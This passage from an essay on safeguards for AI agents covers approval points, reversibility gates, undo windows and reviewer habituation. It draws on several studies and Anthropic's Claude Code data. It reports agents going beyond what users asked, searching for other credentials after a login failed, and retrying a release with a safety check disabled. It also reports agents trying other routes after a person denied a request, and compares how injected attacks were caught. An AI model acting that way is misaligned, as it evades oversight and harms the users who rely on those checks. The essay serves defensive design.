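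The draft ratings are uncertain, so the 118 disagreements are not proven errors by developers. The labels also leave out facts that matter for recovery, including who may restore the earlier state, how long they have and what it costs. No combination of labels can express "refundable for a fee", so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison ended up in another class. A dishonest developer could also label a destructive tool as harmless.

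Asking an AI model to read the tool's description doesn't solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a model to sort 120 tools by what they do. When a rule blocked one type of action, such as deletion, the model's classifications let through 14 per cent of the tools of that type and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. When Yan ran the model repeatedly on ten difficult tools, its classifications of five of them changed between runs.

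### The cost in human attention

An approval point is a moment when the agent must stop and wait for a person to allow the next action. Waghmare and Sufi also used their replay of recorded runs to compare rules for placing these points. The replay covered 2,158 runs of simulated tasks, of which 1,209 were harmless and 949 contained an attacker's instructions. The researchers could link 29 of the attacks to a particular action.

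| When the agent must ask | Attack actions caught | Approval points in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before actions of high severity | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Before every change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| When the reversibility gate requires it | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The reversibility gate needed only nine more approval points in the harmless runs than the rule that required approval before every change. It also caught 11 more attack actions, all of them web visits that could have leaked information. Its advantage therefore came from checking for disclosure rather than from determining which changes could be undone.

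The gate also didn't save reviewers any work. Most changes in these runs were compensable or worse, so both rules required approval for them. Saving a copy before each eligible file change would have removed only one approval point from the harmless runs. A coding agent with a full version history might need far fewer approvals. The replay couldn't show what would happen after a person refused, because the recorded agent carried on regardless.

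Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or someone interrupts it.

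Anthropic reads this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A higher rate of interruptions also doesn't show that users interrupted in time, and the data come mostly from software development, where people can test the work and restore earlier versions. Watching is a weaker safeguard for wire transfers, because a person can stop further transfers but can't recall one that has already gone through.

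Approving each action also has a weakness, because people approve things they shouldn't. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven actions, far below the 96 per cent that Zhang and colleagues assumed. About a third of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Another group, who were asked to approve only the actions that an AI model had flagged, answered ten requests instead of 18 and blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven.

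A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, mostly because they approved the others when asked. Nothing real was at stake in the study, and some participants may have found the extra actions helpful. Yan also recruited more people for the third group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one. Still, the result suggests that setting most permissions to "ask" postpones most decisions until the agent asks, when people may decide less carefully.

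### Harm that appears after the window closes

One objection to relying on undo is that people often discover a mistake too late. If the car rental company checks its archive once a month and can restore deleted files for only seven days, it will catch in time only the deletions made in the seven days before a check. If deletions are equally likely on any day, the company could restore only about 23 per cent of the deleted files.

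The company should use that lower figure for *r* until it checks more often or keeps deleted files for longer. It has fewer options when somebody else sets a short deadline, such as the 30 minutes a broker has to dispute a share trade. In such cases, the company needs a check before the agent acts.

### Small actions that add up

Small mistakes can add up, as they did for the investor whose agent bought the wrong shares every day. They can also become harder to undo as their number grows. Suppose a customer service agent misreads the refund policy and gives 300 customers a $20 credit each. An employee can cancel one credit and notify the customer in ten minutes, but cancelling all 300 takes 50 hours. If customers typically spend the credits after a week, one employee working 40 hours that week can cancel only 240 in time. Repeating a mistake many times therefore lowers *r* as well as multiplying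 the loss.

A limit helps if it comes with a check, as with the investor's daily allowance. If the agent may issue 20 credits a day and an employee reviews five of them each evening before the agent continues, the employee would catch a mistake that affected every credit after at most 20 credits.

Limits can also waste checks on low-risk actions. Zhang and colleagues set a limit on total risk for each simulated run and required closer checks once the agent reached it. With the same amount of computing, the share of harmful runs rose from 7.02 to 11.82 per cent, because the software used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run. Their simulation didn't include an agent that repeats the same misunderstanding, the case where a limit is most useful. Separate limits for each type of action would avoid some of the waste, since a long series of credits would not trigger checks on unrelated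 work.

### Agents that can reach the backups

The formula assumes that a mistake leaves the means of recovery intact. At PocketOS, the request that deleted the live database also made the customer's backups look unavailable. Agents can also try to get around obstacles. In Anthropic's internal incident log, one agent searched for other credentials after a login failed, and another retried a software release with its safety check switched off. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than expected while staying inside their permitted workspace. The study also reports that agents try other routes after a person denies a request.

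Holds, like backups, need to be protected by credentials that the agent doesn't have. The company can test this by giving an employee exactly the agent's access and asking them to delete a test backup or release a held payment. If the employee succeeds, the agent could too. As a further precaution, Claude Code's automatic mode stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, so that a person can find out what it is trying to do.

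Even if the agent lacks the credentials to release a held payment, it can ask an employee to release it. An employee who trusts the agent's explanation may approve a mistaken payment, so the hold's effectiveness still depends on how carefully people review.

### Approval by habit

Reviewers may become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. The average number of comments they wrote on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

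The agents may have improved, in which case more approvals would be reasonable, but the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Still, the drop in comments suggests that at least some of them were looking less closely.

Users of Claude Code accept 93 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because most of the requests may have been fine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 of the reports, the agent's request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show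 what the script will do to the user's files.

The usual proposal is for agents to ask for approval less often and explain more when they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that each request show whether the user can recover from the action. "Delete 214 files, recoverable for seven days" calls for a different decision from "Delete 214 files permanently", although the command may be the same. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that designers have to balance prompting people to think carefully against causing alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to constant warnings.

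Software can take over some routine decisions, but it makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's tests, the automatic checks in Claude Code blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but they missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says the checks should not replace careful human review of important systems. They are more useful for people who would otherwise approve everything.

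### Does undo make people careless?

Bhatia and Neuman suspect that easy recovery will encourage developers to let agents guess more. A developer who wants fewer interruptions can lower the confidence an agent needs before it acts, and rely on undo to repair the extra mistakes. The developer gets a smoother product, but someone else may bear the burden of the repairs, a problem economists call moral hazard. Safety researchers have long debated whether drivers with seat belts or better brakes similarly take more risks.

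Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured for AI agents. In the payment model, the expected loss with a hold is about $10 at an error rate of 1 per cent. The error rate would have to rise to about 4.5 per cent before the company lost as much as it did without the hold. If staff instead checked less carefully because they relied on the hold, it would still reduce losses unless they noticed fewer than about 7 per cent of mistakes. Only severe carelessness would cancel the benefit for these payments, but carelessness could do more harm if developers also made the agent less cautious about actions that nobody can undo.

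An undo feature can also make people trust an agent more without making it more accurate. Yang and colleagues built software that previews a rollback and marks the effects it can't reverse, then had 37 people compare it with an ordinary chat interface. Both showed the same replayed outcomes, but participants trusted the agent more with the rollback software and felt more able to recover from mistakes. Some of that confidence was reasonable, because the software offered more ways to intervene. But in a separate automated test, it restored the protected earlier state in only four of six trials.

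Bhatia and Neuman propose recording every reversal permanently against the agent that caused it, even if no harm remains, much as airlines record near misses. An agent with many reversals would then have to meet a stricter standard before acting alone. This penalty might tempt developers to hide mistakes or avoid triggering a reversal, so someone other than the developer should keep the record. The company could also use the record to measure how often the agent is wrong, how often staff notice in time and what each repair costs, and replace the illustrative figures here with its own.
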